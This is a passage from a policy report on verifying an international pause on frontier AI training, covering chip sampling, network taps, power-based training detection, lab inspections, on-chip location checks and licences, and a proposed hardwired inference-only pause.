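3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the transcript, repeat the training for those stretches, and check that they end up with nearly the same weights. They can't expect an exact match, because hardware noise makes even identical runs drift apart.

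The re-runs take place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run was legal, but they never see the data or the weights.

Random sampling makes this cheap if the cap is high. Suppose the cap is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest runs known in late 2025. A snapshot from below the cap proves nothing, so Shavit counts only the computation beyond it and aims to catch runs that reach at least twice the cap. Doing the second 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take at least 64,000 H100s, or about 0.32% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of logging a snapshot in any 30 days. For a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating chip, inspectors need to examine about

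2.3 ÷ (0.0032 × 0.95) ≈ 760 chips

over the 90 days, or about 3,100 a year. (The 2.3 comes from the 90% target.) Shavit reckons that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three or four people could do it.

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the illegal part of the run needs only about 130 chips, and inspectors would have to examine around 1.5 million chips a year. That would take about 1,500 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, had 280 in 2021.

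Shavit acknowledged that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, so the scheme depends on inspectors noticing the damage afterwards. Other researchers had already fooled early versions of the re-running test with fake transcripts, and Shavit left a reliable version as an open problem. The chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and he found no simple way for the built-in software to tell which jobs were training. Until someone solves that, governments would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would not cover them.

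### Moving the evidence off the chip

Later work has tried to depend less on the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chip designs are closely guarded and that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A new monitoring feature would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. A separate device attached to the cables can be much simpler. Older factories could make it, and rival governments could build it together.

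Harack and his co-authors deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that training works almost as well across many small data centres as in one large one, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. On these assumptions, they judged that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install external devices in as little as several months, but say many questions remain about how much it would cost and how long it would take to install network hardware at scale.

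*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, divides verification into six layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, which record the traffic between them or take physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to evade all six.

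The technical layers are not fully independent. Both kinds of external device need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record, and both schemes that Harack and his co-authors describe need a neutral data centre. A flaw in that facility could undermine several layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that violators could get round the technical layers until much more research is done, though the layers that rely on people need less preparation.

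The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates of what the hardware would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

The main methods differ in what they prove and in how much the host has to reveal:

| Method | What it can show | What the host exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | The chips are still there, and nobody has moved or altered them | Layout of the site | Usable almost at once |
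| Power measurement | Whether the chips' activity looks like the declared work | Timing and rough scale of activity | Tests on one chip and in simulation |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips, or in and out of the site | Traffic, or only hashes of it | Designs and a pilot |
| Re-running samples | The declared work really produced the recorded results | Models and data, inside a neutral facility | A pilot, but no agreed facility |
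| Whole-lab inspection | What the staff and the company's computers are working on | Nearly everything | Needs access, not new equipment |

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies or fingerprints whatever passes through. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could add taps to any existing AI data centre, either at its connection to the outside world or between the machines inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would process the traffic in a way both sides trust. The gateway would produce raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would still have to check whether that use was legal.

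Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing by repeating a random sample of the work. A network tap stores hashes of the traffic as it passes, so the operator can't later substitute different data without being detected. Inspectors later pick some records, the operator supplies the matching data inside a sealed facility, and a computer there repeats the calculation. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 of them has a 95% chance of exposing at least one, however many records there are. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests keeping the powerful machines that repeat the work separate from the small, simple devices that do the hashing and comparing, because the small ones are easier to secure.

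Inference is hard to repeat exactly because two honest runs of the same model can produce slightly different numbers. *DiFR* (2025) therefore uses a statistical test. The operator declares the model, its numerical precision, the settings that control how it picks words, and the random seed. The inspector runs the model on the same questions and answers, then checks whether the results differ from the operator's by more than ordinary numerical noise. If they do, the operator probably used a different model or different settings.

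A successful test proves that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may have done other work too. Inspectors must also check that the declared jobs account for all of the chips' capacity. Baker and his co-authors suggest comparing the declared total with power readings. Power readings alone put only a loose limit on hidden computation, but the limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can repeat the declared work.

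The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot but gives no error rates. According to the same post, the startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Results from that site would be more convincing than a demonstration in which nobody tries to cheat.

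### Reading the power supply

Power measurement has the best published tests so far. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, roughly once a second. This gives the site's electricity use a rhythm that ordinary inference mostly lacks.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulated power data, its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. Because a day has 288 five-minute periods, a site doing no training would still set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings cut false alarms to about one in a thousand days.

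They also tried eight ways of disguising the training, most of which barely helped. The most effective hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the meter still caught 87% of those runs within a day. About one in eight would probably have escaped no matter how long inspectors continued the test. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to get the same result by about 93%. At that rate, even an undetected violator would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as long.

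The main weakness is the reliance on simulation. Kimpson and colleagues took the power pattern for training from published work but had to construct the one for inference themselves, and they haven't checked it against a real facility. Some legitimate jobs, such as processing large batches of documents, may have a rhythm similar to that of training. They also didn't test an operator who uses energy storage to smooth the site's demand. Most moratorium proposals allow small training runs, and the rhythm doesn't show whether a run is small enough to be legal.

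*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from only one chip, an H200. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. Kimpson fitted the detector only to the declared work, rather than to examples of training, and it flagged anything else.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

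That false-alarm rate is hard to interpret, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. If the rate held for every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore most of these, since a large training run should set off thousands of detectors at once, but nobody has tested that. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and the operator didn't adapt the disguises to the detector.

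Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. According to Kimpson, two of them reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways. A second test in one of the studies brought detection back to at least 98%. A detector that learns only from declared work doesn't require inspectors to predict every disguise, but it does require an honest recording of that work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, inspectors notice because the detector usually raises constant alarms. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording over several days and regularly run known training jobs to check that the detector still works.

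An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Inspectors would still have to investigate, so power readings are best for deciding where they should look.

### Whole-lab inspection

In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments needn't wait for any of this equipment. They proposed that the United States and China each place inspectors inside the other's frontier companies. The inspectors would have wide physical access, including to data centres, and could read but not change the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records for suspicious computing jobs.

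Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keep logs of experiments, so giving inspectors access would mostly mean giving them an account. They claim this would work "without needing a single new invention" and could support a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better tools. MIRI makes a similar but narrower claim, that inspectors could almost immediately visit data centres, check chips for tampering and install cameras.

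The proposal covers things that a power meter can't measure. An inspector who sees a large job in the schedule can ask who ordered it and read the code. That would help enforce limits on post-training and on AI systems that do AI research, where inspectors can learn little about a job's purpose from the amount of computation it uses.

These checks are weak because they rely on logs produced by the company under inspection. The company risks prosecution if it lies to its own government, but that government might help it lie to foreign inspectors. Inspectors on the data-centre floor could catch some false records, for example by comparing the job schedule with the machines that are running. They would catch more with power meters that don't rely on the company's software. Inspectors would also need to enter the sites of cloud companies, which serve many customers besides the frontier developers.

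Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection between rival states. The closest trial is METR's work at Anthropic, where the company withheld or redacted sensitive material even though it had chosen the evaluators itself. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival government's staff far more access than METR had. The equipment would allow inspections to start at once, but it is much less clear that inspectors would get permission that soon.

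### Inspection without giving away secrets

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the transparency needed to prove compliance may make a country less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a banned model may also learn how the company builds its models, what the army uses them for, or how to attack the site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even a site's location or total computing power could reveal strategic information. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it was complying.

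Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs and publish research, and a foreign government can bribe insiders or break into computers. On this view, inspectors would mostly see what a capable spy agency could get anyway. This is plausible for many research ideas, but theft takes time and may yield only fragments, while inspectors would have complete and continuous access. The argument also hardly applies to military secrets, which governments protect far more carefully than companies protect theirs.

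A second reply is to have a computer check the secret data and release only the result to inspectors. Shavit's trusted cluster and the neutral data centre of Harack and his co-authors both work this way. The operator submits encrypted data, and both sides approve the test program in advance. Some recent chips support this with a feature called confidential computing, but the UN board doubts that it is secure against every state. A neutral data centre would also hold some of both sides' most valuable secrets, so each would have to trust that the other couldn't break in. Harack and his co-authors list a realistic plan for such a facility among the research still to do.

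Inspectors could instead rely on measurements that reveal little. The UN board notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors can't show what a computation contains, which limits them as evidence but makes them easier for a host to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a list of approved activity patterns, such as one particular model answering questions on 128 H100s. A model's activity should look much the same whether the questions concern sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could study the code while it runs on harmless questions, without seeing any secret ones. A few popular models probably account for much of the world's inference, which would keep the list manageable.

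For military sites, Harack and his co-authors suggest keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing that equipment. They also want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moves them to a secret location under continued monitoring.

If none of this is acceptable, the chips can be switched off. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires this whenever the available methods can't give enough assurance, with inspectors or approved devices confirming that the chips stay off. A chip without power reveals almost nothing, and checking that it is off takes little technology. The owner loses the use of the hardware, so each government has a reason to accept inspection of the chips it wants to keep running.

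Governments could also agree to exempt a small number of chips from inspection, much as Shavit's scheme does. This would be tolerable with a cap near the frontier, since 10,000 uninspected H100s would take years to reach it. The same chips could exceed the Scher draft's lower cap within days, so a government that accepted that cap could keep almost none of its military computing private.

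## Location checks and limits built into chips

Inspectors and power meters can only check chips they can reach, and an owner could move some chips between visits. Chip makers could make this harder with on-chip mechanisms, which are features of a chip's hardware or firmware (its built-in software) that report the chip's location or use, or limit what it can do. An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired" pause would go further by replacing today's chips with ones that can't practically train a new frontier model.

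### Measuring distance by delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message puts an upper limit on how far away it is. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known address creates a random number, signs it cryptographically and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip checks the signature, then signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it.
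3. The server checks the chip's signature, which proves which chip replied, and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the delay into a distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to go there and back:

distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km. Cable detours and the time the chip spends signing add to the delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. Signals travel through air at about 300 km per ms, so inspectors who suspect a radio or laser link should allow 150 km instead.

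A chip's response time is usually enough to identify its region and often its country. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it is at most 1,000 km away (1,500 km if the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum), so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It could be in Malaysia, though, and Shenzhen would be hard to rule out using a server in Hong Kong, just across the border.

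Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough for location checks, at a cost below $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area where software could sign the chip's replies to those servers.

A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. A chip in a registered data centre in Texas could pass the check while training a forbidden model. An owner can also disconnect a chip, and the check then can't show where it went. The checks would mostly help by confirming where honest owners' chips are, which would leave inspectors far fewer chips to look for.

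### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which could require location checks on exported chips to stop smuggling to China. They said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia may privately believe that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor. He said that when he discussed the details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is weak evidence, though it fits Brass and Aarne's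 conclusion.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to any tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. The text would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of the act becoming law. Commerce would choose from about four options for the mechanism, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

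Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrive. The Super Micro case supports this concern, since those involved allegedly used dummy equipment to get past audits. The bill would also do little to enforce a moratorium because it applies to exported chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

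By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The package still had to pass, which it has done every year for half a century. If it becomes law in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to set the requirement.

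### Licences that expire

A location check only produces information, but a licensing system can make a chip slow down or shut off unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. In one design, the chip creates a random number, and the authority signs it along with an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, then uses up the allowance as it works. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

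Ansari describes a version by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small blocks across the chip each make this check and control some essential circuit. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A milder version, which RAND, a policy research organisation, has described, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000 and need about 25 years for a run that normally takes 90 days. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features of its processors in a similar way.

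Suppose a government decides to break the pause just after renewing its licences, and each licence allows 30 days of full use. With 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, it could still do

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

before the chips stopped. That is about a quarter of the compute used in the largest training runs known in late 2025. A government with a million chips could match those runs in 12 days, so its licences would have to be shorter than that. Licences also don't distinguish training from inference. The authority would need other evidence of a violation before refusing to renew one.

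### Limits on the links between chips

A company can serve a model to customers (inference) with just enough chips to hold it, but training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip with fast links to a small fixed group and slow links to everything else should therefore be good at inference but bad at training. One proposal that emerged from a US Commerce Department request for comment would limit links outside the approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would let inspectors restrict the speed and delay of links to separate permitted inference from prohibited training.

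The methods for training across scattered sites also weaken this limit. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes and would need almost two and a half minutes to cross a link of 1 gigabyte per second. The compression in Covenant-72B would reduce that to a second or two. The limit would still hinder developers, because training this way wastes computing power.

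A much slower link might work better, but Ansari found no published analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training without also blocking legitimate scientific computing. Nobody yet makes chips with such limits built in.

### Flexible hardware guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a second processor, the "guarantee processor", that monitors every instruction and piece of data going in or out of the AI chip. This processor sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone breaks in, it erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

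Unlike a licence or location check, the guarantee processor could count the FLOP used for training, record which data went into a model, and prove that the chip did not perform certain operations. Inspectors could get the proof without seeing the model, which would ease the secrecy concerns that make governments reluctant to admit them.

Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but warn that "early versions may need to compromise on security". They think strong physical protection could take several years. The published work doesn't establish how much the second processor would slow the chip. A single flaw in that processor could defeat the whole system.

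### How ready these mechanisms are

The table simplifies Ansari's four grades. "Partial" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research. "Speculative" covers both plausible ideas without a working prototype and ideas with no clear route to one.

| Mechanism | Status | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Partial | Protected areas on chips such as the H100 | A server network and proof that it resists large-scale spoofing |
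| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Speculative | Designs | Working hardware |
| Expiring licences | Partial for cooperative owners, speculative against states | Signed firmware and remote checks for cloud security | Protection against an owner with physical access |
| Built-in limits on links | Speculative | Fast links within small groups of chips | The restriction itself, and an agreed speed |
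| Off-switches throughout the chip | Speculative | A detailed circuit design | Chips that contain it |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | Speculative | Open-source designs for some parts | A secure enclosure and a working prototype |

None of the six is fully available. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its lowest grade for technological readiness to location checks that rely on hardware features. It gives its highest grade to tracking shipments and inspecting data centres, which require no new technology.

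### Tampering

An owner with a government's budget and equipment can study a chip for years. If the owner extracts the chip's secret key, a small computer in Singapore could use it to answer location checks while the chip is in Shenzhen. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into a similar protection, Intel's SGX, which is supposed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner.

Ansari argues that governments should rely on chips that reveal tampering, as Shavit's scheme does, since they probably can't make chips that no state could break into. This works only for chips that inspectors can find, because signs of tampering don't matter to an owner who has already hidden the chip.

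Defeating the locks on 100,000 chips would be a large and risky operation if someone had to open each chip in a laboratory, but a software flaw could unlock all of them at once. A government that relies on hardware locks should therefore worry more about firmware bugs than about someone stealing and dismantling one chip.

### Who can switch the chips off

A government that can refuse licences can shut down another country's AI industry, and it might do so in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering, because many states will refuse to give a rival that leverage. China would have good reason to reject chips that need regular permission from the US government. A criminal who stole the signing key could also issue false licences.

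Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence should need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. With only two members, neither rule works well. If both the United States and China had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one approval were enough, each could keep its own chips running while it cheated. A larger group could use a majority vote, but both powers would have to accept that other states could outvote them. Ansari found no prototype of this kind of shared control and no settled answer to what should happen if one government stops responding.

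### Years to replace older chips

New features would take years to reach most of the world's chips. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years. If the work began at the start of 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Rapid growth in chip production would raise the share of chips covered. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the switch would provide less than 3% of total computing power four years later (1 ÷ 2.5^4 ≈ 2.6%). But those chips would still have more computing power than the whole world has today, unless owners had scrapped some of them. A moratorium needs a plan for them beyond ordinary replacement.

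A moratorium would also have to start before 2032 if dangerous models arrive sooner. Location software could be ready much earlier, and Choussat and Khoja want to begin with human inspectors, who need no new chips.

### The hardwired pause

Eichengreen, Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published their working paper in early October 2026. They propose to build the pause into the chips themselves. Fithian and Holliday described the steps in an interview with Nautilus:

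1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. They find and register the existing chips, and check that nobody uses them for forbidden training.
3. Factories start to make chips that can run models but can't practically train new ones. Governments could also restrict these chips to approved models.
4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.
5. The pause lasts about ten years.

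The two of them and Eichengreen added in Mint that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some chips that can train models, and everyone could see what the scientists there were doing.

The hardwired pause would stop the growth in chips that makes cheating easier, which a simple ban on training would not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing even while both sides obey a training pause, so a government that then cheats in secret can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In the paper's model, halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation supportable for about 32 months, well short of the five-year pause it examines.

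### Whether a chip can be limited to inference

Inference needs only a forward step, in which the chip runs the model to get an answer. Training also needs a backward step, in which the chip calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. So an inference-only chip could leave out or restrict some of the operations that inference doesn't need.

A company with inference chips may be close to having training chips too. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes how Google announced its first AI chip, designed for inference, in May 2016. The next version, which could train models, was already well under way and went into use a year later. Inspectors would therefore need to check the designs that factories produce.

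A newer approach permanently etches a model's weights into the chip. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto startup Taalas, describes a chip built this way for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas claims the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though nobody has published an independent test. The model has only 8 billion weights, and at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips.

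Taalas's chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If other inference-only chips could also do without them, governments might close the production lines for both during a pause, and inspectors could treat any new memory stack as a warning sign. Companies have had little reason to buy such chips because developers replace their best models so often, but a ten-year pause would remove that drawback.

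Most hardware sold for inference today is much less restricted. *Tools For The Job* describes how companies now divide inference into two stages: general-purpose chips, mostly Nvidia's and AMD's, still process the user's prompt, and specialised chips then generate the answer one token at a time. Some of the specialised chips, such as those from Cerebras, can also train models. Governments that banned every chip capable of training would also need replacements for the chips that process prompts.

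### Stopping production altogether

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler option, in which governments halt the production of all new AI chips. They think rival states could easily verify this, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and a government could see from satellite images and electricity use whether one had shut down. They give this method their highest grade for readiness, and they give a medium grade both to inspecting factories to see what they make and to inference-only hardware.

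The hardwired pause therefore gives up some certainty in exchange for a growing supply of useful chips. That may well be worth it, since companies and voters are more likely to tolerate a decade of restrictions if AI services keep getting faster and cheaper. But inspectors would have to check what each wafer in a running factory contains, and a few percent of the industry's output would be enough to break a pause.

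Hidden factories are a smaller worry for now. Barnett raises the possibility of a new manufacturing method that doesn't need enormous plants, but calls it speculative.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that stopping chip production could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control of existing chips. This depends on stopping production before the world has enough hardware. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could in principle do about 7.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation, around 150 times the compute used in the largest training runs known at that time. No one could gather all of them, but an owner with a tenth of the stock could train a model with 15 times as much compute as those runs.

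### The existing stock

Including Nvidia's expected production in 2026, the world will soon have chips with more than 40 million H100-equivalents of computing power that were made before a pause could be built into the hardware. Until factories can replace these chips, a pause would rely on registries and inspections, like any other pause.

In Nautilus, Fithian argued that governments could find most of these chips because they leave paper trails. A business that spends $10 million on computers will report it to the tax authorities, since it would otherwise lose a large deduction. He estimated that repeating GPT-6 Astra's training would take more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and hardware on that scale would leave an especially long paper trail.

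The tax argument works for American companies, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips, whose buyers want no records, or with military chips, which belong to the same government that runs the tax authority. Fithian and his co-authors themselves warned in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

Registered chips are also a problem during the changeover, because their owners would keep using them for inference and might hide some training among it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out what it would take to be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training with today's methods. At least one of these would have to work:

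- **Accounting for the chips' capacity.** The owner proves that declared work uses more than 95% of the chips' computation, or does something similar for their memory.
- **Frequent memory wipes.** Inspectors clear the chips' memory every few minutes, so a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
- **Repeating the outputs.** Inspectors recalculate the answers closely enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. Hidden training would need some way to carry weights or updates between chips.

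According to the article, no known prototype reaches any of these levels. Even the 95% standard would be loose for a very large owner. A company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 50,000 chips in the remaining 5%.

Owners would also resist retiring hardware that still works. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 20 million would cost around $600 billion, though the real value is probably lower because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Companies would demand compensation or a long phase-out, and inspectors would have to keep policing chips that can be used for training until the phase-out ended.

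### Training that consists mostly of inference

The plan's technical weak point is that inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer then updates the weights. Inference-only chips could produce the answers while a smaller set of older chips did the updates.

If 80% of the computation in such a run goes into producing answers, a developer who moved that part to inference-only chips would need 20,000 training chips instead of 100,000. Inspectors would then have to find a hidden site one-fifth as large. The developer could also use inference to create text to train another model. Some training methods, such as evolution strategies, don't need the backward calculation. Evolution strategies make small random changes to the weights, run each altered model, and adjust the weights in the directions that scored best.

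How much this matters depends on what the new chips can run:

| Type of inference-only chip | Can it produce training data? | Can it run a model that is still in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs any model, but lacks the other operations for training | Yes | Yes |
| Runs only models with an official signature | Yes | No, unless someone breaks the lock |
| Has one approved model etched into it | Yes | No, except through add-ons |

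The first type would leave a large gap in the ban. The other two would block the repeated cycle, because the weights change after each round and the chip would either reject the new version or be unable to run it. Under either type, chips could still produce data for distilling an approved model.

The exception for add-ons is a practical concern because, according to *Hardwired*, Taalas's chip has rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust how the main model behaves. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware, load it onto the chip, collect new answers from it and repeat the process. A treaty would have to require approval for adapters as well as models.

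A complete ban on adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a model, would make it hard to repair models whose own weights are etched into silicon. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in such a model after five years, its owner could not fix it by retraining the etched weights. An official body could approve repairs, but it would have to test whether each one also made the model more capable.

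Holliday told Nautilus that recursive self-improvement through training new models wouldn't be feasible on inference-only chips. He is probably right if those chips can run only approved models and the older chips are gone. But the approved models could still help researchers invent better training methods, which could then be used on hidden chips or after the pause.

### Monopoly

If chips ran only approved models, the companies with approved models would have no new competitors for a decade. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that those companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stopped them. Etching a model into silicon would make this worse, because customers would have to buy new hardware to change supplier.

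Governments could approve many models, including open ones that anyone may use, and require the leading developers to license their models at regulated prices. This would take an economic regulator as well as a safety regulator. The approving body would decide which AI systems people could use, and an authoritarian government might approve only models that followed its censorship rules.

The choice of approved models would affect whether countries joined. If the list preserved an American lead, China would be agreeing to run weaker models for ten years or to buy from its rival. If both countries could use the best approved models, American companies would lose much of the advantage they had paid for.

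### The assumption that both powers want to stop

In Nautilus, Holliday said the paper on the hardwired pause only studies a case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing too. It doesn't explain how to persuade an unwilling government. Fithian added that the plan doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. He thought the supply chain could be used to slow a power that openly refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree.

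This does little to answer the political objection from the Internet Governance Project and Hahn. The plan offers two willing but suspicious governments a way to keep an agreement, and even that needs verification tools that Fithian says are still in development. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and Amodei still rejects a pause.

Some advocates think the United States could start a pause alone. Holliday suggested that a temporary American pause might interest China in joining. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to signal that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as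 they could without losing.

Such a pause would have to start with today's chips, because inference-only replacements would take time to produce. The United States would need no new hardware to stop its own companies from training models. Ending production of chips that can be used for training would be harder, since TSMC makes almost all of them and Taiwan would have to agree. If there were a chance the talks would fail, the United States would also hesitate to retire its old chips, because it would need them to resume the race.

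## Monitoring research that needs few chips

A training cap limits how much computation a developer may use, but not how efficiently the developer uses it. Researchers can look for better training methods on small machines, and each improvement reduces the computation needed to train a dangerous model. A critic can therefore argue that progress would continue in small, uninspected laboratories even if governments could register the chips, find the large data centres and check what runs in them. Eventually, on this argument, a forbidden model would need so few chips that a hidden site could train it.

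### How much hardware the experiments took

The best evidence for this objection comes from MIRI, which wants a moratorium. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two strong open models of 2024. All of them concern pre-training, ranging from model designs to ways of splitting work across many chips. For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total FLOP used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the combined speed of the chips.

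Many of the compute totals are tiny. The experiments for the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at half its top speed could repeat them all in about a day.

Barnett found that limiting researchers to 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on his list, as would limiting total computation to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model (about 10^21 FLOP). He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. The Scher draft is looser than either limit, since it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered and lets anyone train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Two-thirds of the innovations on Barnett's list used less than 10^22 FLOP in total.

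The two limits would block partly different work. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Several of these still needed dozens or hundreds of H100-equivalents to test. By Barnett's figures, both limits together would have left roughly a third of the innovations possible, rather than half.

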